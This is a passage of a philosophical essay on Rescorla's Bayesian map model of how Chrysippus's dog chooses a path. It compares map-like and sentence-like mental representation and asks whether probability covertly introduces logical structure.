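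A dog that wanted to be surer would do better to sniff path A again. It would have a 7.5 per cent chance of finding a scent it had missed and so avoiding a wrong turn. On average, that would save 1.5 seconds, so a second sniff would be worthwhile if it took one second but not two. This assumes that the two sniffs succeed or fail independently. If a steady wind had carried the scent away, the dog would probably miss it again.

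With the off-road map included, the probability that the quarry left the road is 0.25. Running down path C without sniffing would then waste five seconds on average, so a two-second sniff would be worthwhile. If the off-road map had started with a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, it would have reached only about 0.03 after two failed sniffs. Running would then waste about 0.6 seconds on average, so the dog should run. It should also run if wrong turns waste little time, for example because it would quickly notice the lack of scent and turn back.

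The dog's failure to sniff the third path is therefore weaker evidence of certainty than it seems. A dog that has deduced that its quarry took path C has no reason to check, but neither may a dog that is only fairly confident, if the result wouldn't change its choice or a mistake would matter little.

### How updating differs from deduction

According to the chapter summary in Lurz, Rescorla focuses on two features of human beliefs and similar states: they have logical form, and they take part in deductive reasoning that is sensitive to that form. In his model, the dog's maps have no logical form, so nothing in the process can be sensitive to it. The objection that using probability covertly introduces logic challenges this claim.

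How the dog came to believe "not A" makes no difference to the deduction, but updating depends on how probable each map made the smell or its absence. An old trail or a strong wind makes the dog more likely to miss the scent, so a failed sniff should then count for less. Updating therefore covers the uncertain step from "no scent here" to "not this way", and it never requires the dog to rule out a path completely.

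Deducing the path from true premises guarantees the right choice, but a dog that updates its maps can still run the wrong way one time in six, even if all its starting assumptions are correct, including how often it misses a scent.

With a perfect nose and only three maps, this last difference disappears. The first sniff leaves maps B and C, just as the first deductive step leaves "B or C", and the second sniff leaves only map C. The dog's certainty still doesn't settle whether it made a deduction. Melis argues that people can be almost certain that the sun will rise tomorrow without having deduced it, and that they can follow a long mathematical proof correctly and still doubt the result.

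The two processes may also differ in how widely they apply. The philosopher Tyler Burge argues that apes deduce when they choose by exclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* lists his work under logical reasoning and Rescorla's under statistical reasoning. Aguilera (2018), in *Why the Content of Animal Thought cannot be Propositional*, explains that Burge argues this partly because logical rules apply to any subject and he thinks animals exclude options across different subjects. Aguilera objects that an animal that excludes options when it looks for food may be unable to do so in its social life, and that nobody should assume the ability transfers without evidence.

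If the dog worked with maps of places, we would expect its ability to be this narrow. But a narrow ability would not rule out deduction, since a dog might have a general rule but few kinds of thought to apply it to. A broad ability would not rule out maps either. Seager suggests in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that an animal's maps could represent all sorts of properties besides geography, including how valuable or useful things are. But the more subjects the maps can cover, the less we can tell from the range of an animal's inferences whether it uses maps or sentences.

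### What Rescorla claims

In his abstract, Rescorla claims only that his explanation is as good as the deductive one. To undermine the argument that the dog's behaviour shows it must be deducing, he needs only another process that would produce the same behaviour. He thinks many psychology experiments that supposedly show deduction in animals can likewise be explained without logical reasoning or logically structured mental states.

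None of this shows that dogs update maps. Bayesian theory began as an account of how people ought to reason, so even a proof that the dog's choice was rational would not reveal how it made the choice. Rescorla argues in his 2024 book that when a Bayesian model successfully explains a mental process, we have good reason to believe that it describes the process at least approximately. He has in mind models that are mathematically precise and well confirmed. But the model of Chrysippus's dog explains one scene from a story, and nobody has measured how often the dog misses a scent or how likely it thinks each path is.

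In *The Philosophy of Animal Minds* (2010), a review of the collection, Arango Muñoz finds the model promising but objects that Rescorla gives no decisive reason to prefer it to a language of thought. He argues that Rescorla has shown at most that the model is coherent and useful and might explain other kinds of thinking. Arango Muñoz reads Rescorla as offering a "better" explanation than deduction, which is a stronger claim than the one in the abstract. If Rescorla claims only that the explanations are equally good, the objection does little to weaken his argument, because a coherent alternative is enough to show that the dog's behaviour doesn't prove deduction.

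The objection has more force against the larger view that animals think in a fundamentally different way from humans. Having two equally good explanations of the dog shows that this view is possible, but gives no reason to believe it. A defender of a language of thought could also accept the model's probabilities without its maps. As Rescorla notes in the 2024 book, probabilities can attach to sentences instead of sets of possibilities, and psychologists have used models of this kind to explain how people reason about causes, kinship and analogies. A dog could therefore give the mental sentences A, B and C the same probabilities as the three maps, update them in the same way after each sniff, and run down the same path. Evidence that dogs weigh probabilities would count against the simple deductive account, but it would not show that they use maps.

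## Are maps built differently from sentences?

Rescorla's model gives the dog maps instead of mental sentences. If maps were only sentences in another notation, a dog that shifted probability among maps would still have a language of thought. Philosophers have mostly argued about this using paper maps, whose parts anyone can inspect. They broadly agree that maps are compositional, but disagree about whether maps involve predication (applying a general term to an object) and whether they have logical structure.

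A simple map of six squares of countryside can illustrate the dispute. Each word in the table stands for a marker on the map, such as a patch of colour or a small symbol.

| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North** | trees | trees | |
| **South** | pond | | burrow |

### Maps as a kind of sentence

In *Parts and Places*, Casati and Varzi (1999) gave maps a formal semantics, a set of rules that determine what a map represents from what its parts represent. Blumson (2010) explains in *Maps and Meaning* that they treat a region of a map like a name and a colour like a predicate, so colouring the north-west square green is like writing "The north-west square is wooded".

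All the regions of one colour make up what Casati and Varzi call an atomic stage. The example has three: trees, pond and burrow. A stage is true if it meets two conditions:

1. The places it marks have the feature.
2. The other places on the map lack it.

The whole map is true if all its stages are true. The trees stage contains six claims, two that a square has trees and four that a square has none. The other two stages also contain six claims each, so the map contains 18 claims, 14 of which say that something is absent from a square. The map therefore works like a long sentence whose parts are joined by "and".

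These rules help explain how people understand maps they have never seen before. Each of the three markers can be present or absent in each of the six squares, so the grid allows 2¹⁸, or 262,144, different maps. A reader who knows what the three markers and six squares stand for can understand any of them.

Blumson argues in *Mental Maps* (2012) that maps share a second feature with language, recursion. A recursive rule can apply to its own results, as "the father of" can apply to "the father of Annette". Contour lines follow such a rule. If the innermost circle marks 200 metres and each circle around it marks 10 metres less than the one inside it, the fifth circle marks 160 metres, and the same rule covers any number of further circles.

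One objection is that maps have no natural smallest parts. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson point out that one could cut a map into many different jigsaw puzzles, with no reason to treat one puzzle's pieces, rather than another's, as the map's basic units. Blumson replies that the rules can start from medium-sized parts, such as a contour line. He thinks the right way to divide a map is the one that matches the separate abilities of the people who read it, a test he borrows from Gareth Evans, who proposed it for sentences. Blumson also grants that recursion explains only some of the variety of maps. On a map with a scale, a mapmaker can represent endlessly many distances by moving two symbols closer together or further apart, without applying any rule twice.

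The comparison between regions and names is less convincing, and Blumson himself criticises it in *Maps and Meaning*. On a freehand map, every small change to a coastline produces a new region. If regions were like names, the reader would have to learn what each of infinitely many regions stands for. Camp (2018), in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, adds that a map need not refer to any particular place. A drugstore chain might send every branch the same plan showing where to put the toothbrushes and the soda. The plan doesn't refer to any particular branch, but each branch either matches it or doesn't.

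So maps share compositional and recursive structure with sentences, but this doesn't give the dog a way to represent "or" or "not", because applying the contour rule repeatedly produces only heights.

### What does a blank square mean?

*Predication and cartographic representation* (Rescorla 2009) starts from Casati and Varzi's second condition. The formula "Fa" applies the predicate F to the object *a* and leaves open whether anything else is F. Likewise, "The north-west square is wooded" leaves open whether the south-east square is wooded. But if the map has no tree marker in the south-east square, that seems to mean there are no trees there. Rescorla concludes that attaching a marker to a place is a different operation from attaching a predicate to a name.

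He also compares the effects of deleting a part from a sentence and from a map, in a passage quoted in Aguilera's *Heterogeneous inference with maps*. Deleting "Jack" from "Jack is hungry" leaves something that is neither true nor false, whereas deleting the marker in the north-west square leaves a complete map that now shows open ground there.

Blumson thinks the blank squares get their apparent meaning from what readers expect of a map-maker. Suppose two people are choosing between Spain and Portugal, and one remarks that Portugal is too mountainous. The other will gather that Spain is not, although the remark doesn't state this. Similarly, readers assume a helpful map-maker would have marked any other trees. On this view, Casati and Varzi should drop their second condition, which would leave the example with only its four positive claims.

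Rescorla had anticipated this reply. If we cut the blank squares out of the map, the four positive claims remain, but the map no longer suggests anything about the missing squares. He argues that two maps that make the same claims should also create the same expectations. Blumson answers that what a statement suggests can also depend on what it mentions. "Portugal is too mountainous and Australia is Australia" claims no more than "Portugal is too mountainous", but because it mentions Australia, it may suggest that Australia is not too mountainous. A blank square brings up a place in the same way, unlike a hole in the paper.

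Camp agrees with Rescorla that maps lack predication, but she puts less weight on absence. A sketch of the route to a party might show a petrol station at a crucial turning without implying that there are no others on the way. Greenberg, in *Map Semantics and the Geography of Meaning*, finds that readers' expectations vary with the type of map and marker, and even between parts of one map. If a printed hiking map shows no lake, there is almost certainly no lake, but a map on a napkin may leave out anything irrelevant, so absence does not reliably distinguish maps from sentences.

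Blumson's explanation is also hard to extend to a map in a dog's mind, since no helpful map-maker drew it for the dog to read. A blank on that map would mean "nothing here" or "unknown" depending on how the dog used the map, for example whether it searched unmarked places. The model of the dog requires map A to rule out that the quarry took path B. The blank on path B does this if blanks mean absence. Otherwise, something else must make the maps incompatible, such as a rule that an animal's marker can show only one route.

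### Combining parts by arranging them

Camp's main argument is about how the parts of a map combine. She identifies four features common to the leading accounts of propositional structure, the kind of structure sentences have. The parts combine one or two at a time, the same operation can combine parts of almost any kind, the parts play unequal roles, and the result can be part of something larger. "Bob loves Mary" and "Mary loves Bob" differ in meaning because of the unequal roles, and either can be part of a longer sentence.

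Placing a marker on a map can express much less, because it always means that something is at a certain place. A sentence can also describe the burrow as old, or as dangerous to dogs. To add "old" to the map, one would have to put a marker for it in the burrow's square, which would mean only that something old is there. Camp's family tree for baboons is limited in a similar way, because its branches always represent descent.

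On the other hand, maps are easy to keep up to date. If the burrow turns out to be in the north-east square, moving its marker up by one square corrects everything at once. The map now shows the burrow directly east of the trees and no longer due east of the pond. Someone who had written the original information as a list of sentences might have these three:

- The burrow is in the south-east square.
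- The burrow is due east of the pond.
- The burrow is south-east of the trees.

Correcting the first sentence leaves the other two false. The list can therefore become inconsistent, whereas moving the burrow on a map automatically changes its direction from the pond. Camp concludes that "and" is the wrong model for how the parts of a map combine. "And" requires only that each part be true, but the parts of a map must also stand in the right spatial relations to one another.

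This argument is strong against a list that stores directions separately, but weaker against one that stores only each object's coordinates and calculates directions when needed. Changing the burrow's coordinates in the second kind of list would change every answer about its direction. Camp replies that directions still have to be derived from such a list, whereas a map represents them directly. That difference is clear in theory but harder to find in a brain or a computer. For Camp, a mental representation counts as a map if its elements stand in relations that change together automatically, in the pattern that the represented places would follow. It doesn't have to be a tiny drawing. Whether a robot's stored coordinates qualify depends on how its program uses them.

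Blumson objects to the earlier version of Camp's view in *Thinking with Maps* (2007). He agrees that maps resemble what they represent, but he thinks this explains only why people find them convenient. A community that didn't notice the resemblance could use the same maps by convention, with the same rules for combining their parts. That seems right about resemblance in general, but the updating argument is about what happens when someone changes the map. The arrangement of the markers affects this whether or not anyone notices the resemblance.

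Greenberg's account falls between the two views. A marker's type expresses a property by convention, much as a word does, and its position picks out an object by matching the layout of the land. A single marker therefore fills both roles that a simple sentence divides between its subject and its predicate. For Greenberg, maps, like sentences, attribute properties to objects, but they do so by different means.

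Aguilera reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing three kinds of predication, each named after a philosopher.

| Kind | How it works | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Fregean | A separate symbol has an open place for a name. It can also combine with "all" or "some", as in "All burrows are dry". | Only in sentences |
| Burgean | An arbitrary symbol attributes a property to a particular thing, as a circle on the London Tube map marks a station as an interchange. | In maps |
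| Sellarsian | The arrangement of symbols represents a relation, as when "A" written above "B" means that A is above B. | In maps |

On these definitions, Rescorla and Camp are right that maps lack the kind of predicates that logicians study, and Casati, Varzi and Blumson are right that maps attribute features to places. Much of the dispute is therefore about how broadly to use the word "predication". The dispute also matters less for explaining the dog's reasoning than it may seem, because a disjunctive syllogism needs "or" and "not" but not predicates.

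### Why there is no map of "not" or "or"

The statement that the six-square map is wrong is the map's negation. It is true if at least one of the map's 18 claims is false, and so if any of the other 262,143 maps of the grid is accurate. Drawing one of those maps would not express the negation, because it would commit the map-maker to that particular arrangement. Much the same holds if blanks mean nothing and the map makes only its four positive claims. The negation is then that at least one of the four is false, and no arrangement of markers can represent this without specifying which.

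Maps can represent some negative facts. If a blank square means absence, erasing the burrow symbol from a square represents that there is no burrow there. But this method can only deny one feature at one place, and it cannot represent that another map is mistaken.

Disjunction is just as difficult to represent on a map. Suppose a walker knows that the only burrow is in either the north-east or the south-east square. Markers in both squares would show two burrows, and leaving both blank would show none or lose the information. A marker on the line between the squares would put the burrow in a third place. Camp notes a related difficulty with "some". A map cannot represent merely that someone in a red shirt is carrying a gun, because it has to put that person somewhere.

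Camp accepts that map-makers can add conventions to overcome such limits. They could stripe both eastern squares to mean that the burrow is in one or the other. She argues that this works because of the meaning they have given the stripes, and that the parts of the map still combine in the same way. More complex thoughts would quickly need more conventions. Stripes alone could not show that either the burrow is in the north-east, or it is in the south-east and the pond is dry.

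For Blumson, the missing connectives are an accident of the maps people happen to use. He points out that maps already have something like "and", since a map is true if and only if all its stages are true. He also cites a system of diagrams by the logician Charles Sanders Peirce, in which placing two statements side by side means "and", and a circle around a statement means "not". The walker could use these devices as follows:

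1. Draw a map with the burrow in the north-east, and circle it.
2. Beside it, draw a map with the burrow in the south-east, and circle that too.
3. Draw a larger circle around both.

The result means that the two maps are not both wrong, so at least one is right. Since "and" and "not" are enough to define all the standard connectives, Peirce's system can express anything those connectives can.

This shows that pictures and logic can be combined, but not that ordinary maps already have logical structure. Peirce's circle is a logical symbol, and its position doesn't represent where anything is on the ground. If a dog's mind contained such circles, it would have the "not" that the deductive account needs, and it could build "or" as the walker does.

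The missing connectives are a serious problem for anyone who thinks that *all* thought is map-like. Frank Ramsey described belief as a map by which we steer, and several later philosophers took up the idea. But people can believe that a burrow is in one of two places without believing that it is in either one in particular. A defender of this view could say that the thinker has two maps, but a thinker who took both to be accurate would believe there were two burrows. Something outside both maps, whether a symbol or a set of probabilities, would have to make them alternatives.

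Rescorla can accept this, because his model already adds probabilities to the maps, and he doesn't need to explain all human thought. In another paper from 2009, which Blumson quotes, he argues that even if maps did have logical form, a navigating robot's processes would not use it. Blumson replies that the difference from deduction then comes from the probabilities, not the maps. If the process can run on maps without using their logical form, a similar process could run on sentences without using theirs.

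### Could a set of maps express "if"?

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has asked how a map could represent a conditional, an "if" statement. William Seager suggests, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that this may stop being a problem once a mind has a system of related maps with changing probabilities. He doesn't work out an example, but the six squares can provide one.

Take the conditional "If the fox is at the pond, the hare is in the burrow", and suppose that the hare is always either in the burrow or among the trees. A dog could then have four maps with these probabilities:

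| | Hare in the burrow | Hare among the trees |
|---|---|---|
| **Fox at the pond** | 0.2 | 0 |
| **No fox** | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If the dog sees the fox at the pond, the probabilities of the two maps without a fox drop to 0, and the probability of the map with the fox at the pond and the hare in the burrow rises to 1. If it sees the hare among the trees, it becomes certain that there is no fox. Someone who accepted the conditional should draw both conclusions. The dog also avoids the common mistake of reversing the conditional. If it sees the hare go into the burrow, the probability of the fox rises only from 0.2 to 0.5, because the hare sometimes goes there when there is no fox.

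The maps can also represent a less certain conditional. With 0.18 and 0.02 in the top row, a dog that saw the fox would be 90 per cent confident that the hare was in the burrow. In one respect, this is closer to everyday thinking than the "if" of elementary logic, which makes a conditional true whenever its first part is false. Suppose that the fox comes only 2 per cent of the time, and the hare is always among the trees when it does. In elementary logic, "if the fox is there, the hare is in the burrow" would be 98 per cent probable, because the fox is so rarely there. But people would normally call that conditional false, and a dog with these maps would expect to find the hare among the trees when it saw the fox.

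So Seager's suggestion works for a simple conditional that guides what an animal expects. It has at least three limitations:

- If the dog is certain that there is no fox, every map with a fox has a probability of zero, and the maps no longer determine where the hare would be if there were one. People can easily think about cases that they are sure will not happen.
- Each further yes-or-no question doubles the number of maps. Twenty such questions would require more than a million, unless the dog had some way of leaving out what was irrelevant.
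- The conditional is spread across the whole set of maps, so no single item in the dog's mind stands for it. The dog has nothing to put inside a longer thought, such as "If the hare hides whenever the fox comes, the fox will go hungry".

The third limitation matters for Bermúdez's argument, which was about whether animals can think about one another's beliefs. To believe that another dog accepts the conditional, a dog would have to represent that dog's whole set of maps and their probabilities. The suggestion doesn't explain how it could do that. Chrysippus's dog has the easier task of reaching a conclusion about its quarry.

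### Are "map" and "language" useful categories?

The philosopher Kent Johnson argued in 2015 that this whole debate relies on categories that are of no use to science. Researchers can learn something from finding that a representation has a particular feature, such as spatial arrangement or a symbol for "not", but in his view they learn nothing further from classifying it as a map or a language. He took a simple logical language and added several features that supposedly distinguish maps, creating a hybrid he called a "manguage". He questioned what the two broader categories explain if their features are so easy to combine.

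Everyday representations partly support Johnson. Camp notes that many maps contain words and that sign languages systematically use pictorial elements. She answers that she wants to find out which differences between systems matter and what effects they have, not to draw a sharp boundary between natural kinds. This concedes a good deal to Johnson but keeps the part of the debate that bears on the dog. One can ask whether anything in the dog's mind works like "or" and "not", and whether its choice depends on them, instead of asking whether it thinks in maps.

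A defender of the categories could also argue that some features are hard to combine. Suppose we add an "or" to the six-square map by linking burrow markers in the north-east and south-east squares. The map no longer shows a single direction from the pond to the burrow, and moving the pond changes two possible directions instead of one. That part of the map has lost the definite relations that made it easy to read. This would explain why systems that represent by spatial arrangement tend to lack "or", and a category that predicts such a pattern is of some use.

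If Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum are right that their six properties tend to occur together, "language of thought" is a useful category for the same reason, even though hybrids are possible. Johnson's invented notation shows that someone can design a mixed system, but it takes psychology to determine whether evolution has tended to produce mixed systems or separate ones.

### Reasoning with maps and sentences together

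Maps can support reasoning without connectives. If a walker marks an oak one square north of the burrow, the map also shows that the oak is north-east of the pond. Someone working from sentences would have to infer this from separate statements about the burrow, the oak and the pond. Researchers who study diagrams call such extra information a "free ride". According to Aguilera, most philosophers who write about reasoning with maps, including Rescorla and Camp, discuss only inferences that stay within maps.

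Aguilera is more interested in inferences that combine a map with a sentence. In her example, Sally is near Victoria station in London and wants to go to Brixton. She has heard that a single cash fare between zones 1 and 2 is £5.90. The Tube map shows Victoria in zone 1 and Brixton in zone 2, so she concludes that her journey will cost £5.90. She needs both the map and the sentence, because the map doesn't give fares and the sentence doesn't mention either station. Aguilera thinks they can work together because both represent stations as being in zones, the sentence with a predicate and the map by the position of a circle.

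Aguilera argues that Sally need not turn the map into sentences, such as "Brixton is in zone 2", before reasoning with it. She says this would be wasted effort, because the map already makes the information available. She also doubts that any one sentence could replace the map, which supports many other conclusions about fares and connections. But she accepts that whether people do translate maps into sentences is a question for experiments.

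In this example, the sentence gives the general rule about fares, and the map gives the particular facts it applies to. A dog might likewise combine maps with mental symbols for "or" and "not", as in the mixed thoughts that Porot and Mandelbaum describe. So even if the dog represents the crossroads with maps, it might still be deducing which path to take.

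## Does probability bring logical structure back in?

If Blumson is right, only the probabilities make the dog's updating different from deduction. That difference would disappear if assigning probabilities implicitly involved "not" and "or". William Seager, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, lists among the obvious objections to the model that language-like representations might "sneak in the back door" with the machinery of probability. He thinks Rescorla handles the objection well, but his review doesn't describe the reply. Much of the material for a reply is in Rescorla's later writing on Bayesian models, though that writing isn't about the dog.

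The objection can mean at least five different things, and some versions are much better than others.

### "Not" and "or" in the mathematics

The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov gave probability theory its standard form in 1933. His theory assigns probabilities to sets of possible outcomes, which mathematicians call *events*. As Rescorla explains in his 2024 book, the collection of events must meet three conditions:

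1. It includes the set of all outcomes.
2. If it includes a set, it also includes the set of all the other outcomes (the *complement*).
3. If it includes several sets, it also includes the set of everything that is in at least one of them (the *union*).

The complement of an event corresponds to "not", and the union of two events corresponds to "or", so one might conclude that any creature with probabilities must have thoughts containing "not" and "or". If the dog's outcomes are its three maps, there are eight events. The table gives their probabilities for a dog that misses one scent in ten and has just smelled nothing on path A.

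| Maps in the set | In words | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | 0 |
| A | "A" | 0.05 |
| B | "B" | 0.48 |
| C | "C" | 0.48 |
| A and B | "A or B", or "not C" | 0.52 |
| A and C | "A or C", or "not B" | 0.52 |
| B and C | "B or C", or "not A" | 0.95 |
| All three | "A or B or C" | 1 |

The dog can store just the probabilities of the three maps instead of all eight numbers. The others follow by addition, which the dog need not do unless it has a use for the result. Rescorla makes a similar point about bell curves. Suppose the quarry is somewhere in an open field, and the dog's probabilities for its distance form such a curve. Two numbers, the average and a measure of spread, then determine the probability of every event, such as "between 40 and 60 metres away", even though there are infinitely many events and no brain could list a probability for each.

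Sometimes the dog would act as if it thought "my quarry took B or C" without needing a thought that contains "or". Suppose paths B and C ran together for the first hundred metres. A dog with these probabilities should set off along the shared stretch. To choose it, the dog only has to consider how well each choice would turn out on each map, giving more weight to the more probable maps. Maps B and C both count in favour of the shared stretch, and the dog never has to join them into a single thought.

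The table also shows that the mathematics captures which possibilities a thought allows, but not how the thought is built. "Not A" and "B or C" are the same set, whereas a language of thought would have two sentences for it, built from different parts. Fodor's mechanism for deduction works by matching those parts, which sets don't have.

Fodor insisted on this distinction. When someone believes that P and Q, he wrote, practically everybody agrees that *what* they believe is complex. The language of thought hypothesis adds that the mental state also has parts, one for P and one for Q. In a passage quoted in Rescorla's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Fodor says that the issue is "the complexity of mental events and not merely the complexity of the propositions". By this standard, a dog can give a probability of 0.95 to something that we would describe with "or", but we can't infer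 the format of its thoughts from that.

Probabilities can also attach to sentences, and that version of the mathematics uses "or", as a critic might point out. But if both versions describe the same probabilities, we can't tell from either what is in the dog's brain. Rescorla makes a related distinction between a mental state and the mathematics used to describe it. For example, the curve for a person's expectations about speed looks different in feet per second than in metres per second, although the expectations are the same.

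So the argument from the mathematics fails. But the comparison with units is limited, because units are arbitrary, whereas both versions of the theory require the probabilities of rival hypotheses to add up in the same way. If the model does bring in logic, it more likely does so through this requirement.

### Do probabilities that add up to one contain an "or"?

A dog that deduces starts from the premise that its quarry took path A, B or C. Updating maps may implicitly rely on the same premise, since map C becomes more probable only because the three probabilities must add up to one.

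To see how much this matters, suppose the dog never adjusts its weights to add up to one. Each map starts with a weight of 0.333, and the dog multiplies that weight by 0.1 whenever the map predicts a scent the dog doesn't smell.

| | Map A | Map B | Map C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sniffing | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |
| After smelling nothing on path A | 0.033 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.7 |
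| After smelling nothing on path B | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.333 | 0.4 |

The weight of map C never changes. Path C becomes the best choice because the other two get worse. Dividing the last row by its total would turn the weights into the familiar probabilities, but it would also multiply every expected gain and loss by the same factor, so the dog would make the same choice. Rescorla notes that the divisor in Bayes's rule mainly makes the probabilities add up to one, and that computing it may be impossible in practice when there are many hypotheses. The dog therefore doesn't need this division, which was the step that looked most like a disjunctive premise.

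The restricted hypothesis space still contains something like the premise, though. The dog treats the maps as mutually exclusive, which amounts to "at most one of these", and has no map for any other possibility, which amounts to "at least one of these".

Rescorla accepts that a system can store information in this way. In his article on Bayesianism for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he gives the example of models of how children learn a language. These models usually consider only certain grammars, and leaving out the others encodes prior information. But this doesn't settle whether a process *represents* the information built into it.

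The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a version of this question in 1977. A programmer had told him that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped predict the program's moves, but nothing in the program stated such a rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor answered by distinguishing representations from the rules for manipulating them. In his view, the program must explicitly represent board positions, but it needs to represent a rule explicitly only if it consults that rule while choosing a move.

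Anyone who thinks the dog deduces also needs this distinction to avoid Lewis Carroll's regress. So they can't claim that the map model represents "exactly one of these" merely because its updating process conforms to that constraint.

But the dog's set of maps is less like a rule of inference than this suggests. The rule for disjunctive syllogism is the same in every inference, whereas the set of maps has to change with the situation. At a crossroads with four paths, the dog needs four maps, or perhaps only three if one path is under water. Like a premise, the set depends on what the dog sees, guides what it does, and can be wrong. Kolmogorov's theory also gives the set of all outcomes a probability of 1, which Rescorla equates with certainty. So in Rescorla's terms, the dog is certain that its quarry took A, B or C.

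This version of the objection therefore has some force. The dog's set of maps does the job of a disjunctive premise, so someone who calls any state with that job a disjunctive thought can say the dog has one. But the thought would still lack logical structure, because a set of three maps has no part that means "or" and that the dog could also use in other thoughts, such as "If it took A or B, it is heading for the river".

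So Rescorla's model doesn't use logically structured mental states, but it may still involve logical reasoning. Eliminating alternatives until one is left might reasonably count as logical reasoning, whatever format the alternatives are represented in.

### Is a probability a predicate?

"Map C is probable" has the same grammar as "Jack is hungry". If giving a map a probability means applying a predicate to it, the model brings in predication and also requires the dog to think about its own maps, which seems cognitively demanding for a dog.

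Defenders of a language of thought have already dealt with a similar problem about belief. On Fodor's theory, to believe that whales are mammals is to have a mental sentence with that meaning play a certain role in one's reasoning and decisions. Philosophers call this having the sentence in one's "belief box". The sentence doesn't contain the words "I believe that". Similarly, a map's probability may consist in how strongly the map influences the dog, without the dog having to think that the map is probable.

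Having probabilities and judging probabilities also seem to be separate abilities in people. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people often make basic mistakes when they judge which possibility is most probable, such as rating a combination of two things as more probable than one of the two alone. Rescorla argues that people's minds may still use probabilities despite such mistakes, just as a student who does badly in a logic class may still make deductions.

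Neuroscientists have proposed two main ways a brain might represent probabilities without sentence-like symbols. In one, a group of neurons encodes the numbers that describe a probability curve. Each neuron responds most strongly to one value of some quantity, such as a direction. In one version, the average of these preferred values, weighted by how much each neuron fires, gives the centre of the curve. More firing overall means a narrower curve, and so greater confidence.

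The other proposal is *sampling*. The brain draws possibilities at random, and the probability of each is its chance of being drawn. A dog that worked this way would have one map in mind at a time. Giving map C a probability of 0.83 would mean drawing it about five times in six. The dog would attach no number to map C, so it would have nothing that could be a predicate.

Rescorla describes a family of sampling methods called Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which the chances change from draw to draw and gradually approach the probabilities that Bayes's rule requires. After two failed sniffs, map C has ten times the weight of either of the others, and a dog could use a simple method of this kind:

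1. Bring one of the three maps to mind at random.
2. Pick one of the other two at random.
3. If the new map has at least as much weight as the current one, switch to it. If it has less, switch with a probability equal to the new weight divided by the current weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

From map A, the dog always accepts a switch to map C. From map C, it accepts a switch to map A only one time in ten. The chance that it has map C in mind starts at 0.33, rises to 0.63, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.82 over the next four rounds, and approaches 0.83. The dog compares only two maps at a time and never works out a total across all three. The chances add up to one because it always has exactly one map in mind. But it draws from a stock of three maps, which still has the same function as a disjunctive premise.

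Some errors suggest that human minds use sampling. If people see a random number before they estimate a quantity, their estimates tend to be too close to that number. Falk Lieder and colleagues explained this in 2018 as sampling that starts from the random number and stops too early. Their explanation fits the finding that the bias is worse under time pressure. But this evidence is about people, not other animals, and Rescorla says that no theory of how brains hold probabilities is well confirmed yet.

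With only three maps, a brain could also store three explicit numbers. A stored "0.83" linked to map C would be more like a predicate. But the dog could apply it only to its own maps, and a disjunctive syllogism doesn't need predicates anyway. The argument from predication therefore fails if the dog uses sampling, and establishes little if it uses a list of numbers.

Sampling also makes it harder to tell whether an animal represents probabilities or only behaves as if it did, because the probabilities are harder to find in its brain. The philosopher Ned Block illustrates this with a 2016 experiment by Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh, who divided each pea plant's roots between two pots with the same average level of nutrients. The level was constant in one pot and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when the average was high, and more in the variable pot when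 it was low. Someone who weighed the probabilities could sensibly make the same choices, but plants have no nervous system and presumably don't weigh probabilities.

Rescorla replies that a plant can be sensitive to how much the nutrients vary without having any degree of confidence about them. Nobody has produced a Bayesian model of root growth, let alone one that explains more than ordinary plant physiology would. By contrast, Bayesian models of human perception and navigation explain several effects at once and make accurate numerical predictions. The dog falls somewhere between these cases, because it has a brain but the Bayesian model of how it chooses has no measurements to explain.

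If the dog has a probability of 0.83 for map C, that number describes how strongly the map influences the dog, and many physical arrangements could make it true. Logical structure concerns how a thought is built, so a thought with the structure of an "or" must have the "or" as one of its parts. This difference matters because a critic could also turn Rescorla's view against him, arguing that if a probability can be real without any symbol for it in the brain, perhaps an "or" can be too. The argument overlooks the extra requirement that the "or" be part of the thought.

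### Does smelling nothing require "not" and "if"?

The dog's evidence is that there is *no* scent on path A, which looks like a negative thought. To use this evidence, the dog also seems to need a conditional such as "If my quarry had taken this path, I would probably smell it".

The dog's evidence is that it sniffed path A and its nose responded weakly. The mere absence of a smell can't be the evidence, because before it runs the dog hasn't smelled anything on path C either. It hasn't sniffed there, so this shouldn't affect its probabilities. A weak response is one value on a scale, like a low reading on a thermometer. It can only be about smell, whereas a mental "not" could attach to any thought. Similarly, the robot in the corridor doesn't need a "not" when its sensor detects a wall instead of a door.

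Rescorla goes further. Following Tyler Burge, he thinks that perception turns sensory stimulation into representations of the world without representing the stimulation itself. If the dog's sense of smell works like this, the evidence that changes its probabilities need not be a thought at all, let alone a negative one. This reply works better for a dog that updates its probabilities while it sniffs than for one that remembers an hour later that path A was empty, although the dog might store that fact as a mark on a map.

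With sampling, the dog could do without the "if" as well. Suppose it imagines 30 hunts, ten for each path. In each one it sniffs paths A and B, missing a real scent one time in ten. Whenever it actually sniffs a path, it discards the imagined hunts that don't match the result.

| Imagined hunts remaining | Quarry on path A | Quarry on path B | Quarry on path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sniffing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
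| After smelling nothing on path A | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| After smelling nothing on path B | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The quarry is on path C in ten of the last twelve imagined hunts, which gives the same 0.83 as Bayes's rule. Random draws would only come close to these numbers. The imagined hunts reflect the fact that trails usually smell, but the dog doesn't need a thought of the form "if this, then that". Rescorla describes something similar in the control of movement. The brain uses a *forward model* to predict how the body will move in response to a command, and corrects the prediction using sensory information.

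So the dog needs neither "not" nor "if" for this hunt. The case for "if" would be stronger if the dog were more flexible. In a strong wind, the dog should imagine missing more trails. It could learn this gradually from experience, as a change in how it imagines hunts. But if it had learned about wind in another setting and gave less weight to its failed sniffs the first time it hunted in a gale, it would be applying general knowledge to a new case. The model doesn't explain how the dog stores that knowledge. Separate maps for windy and calm days would bring back the problem of an ever-doubling number of maps.

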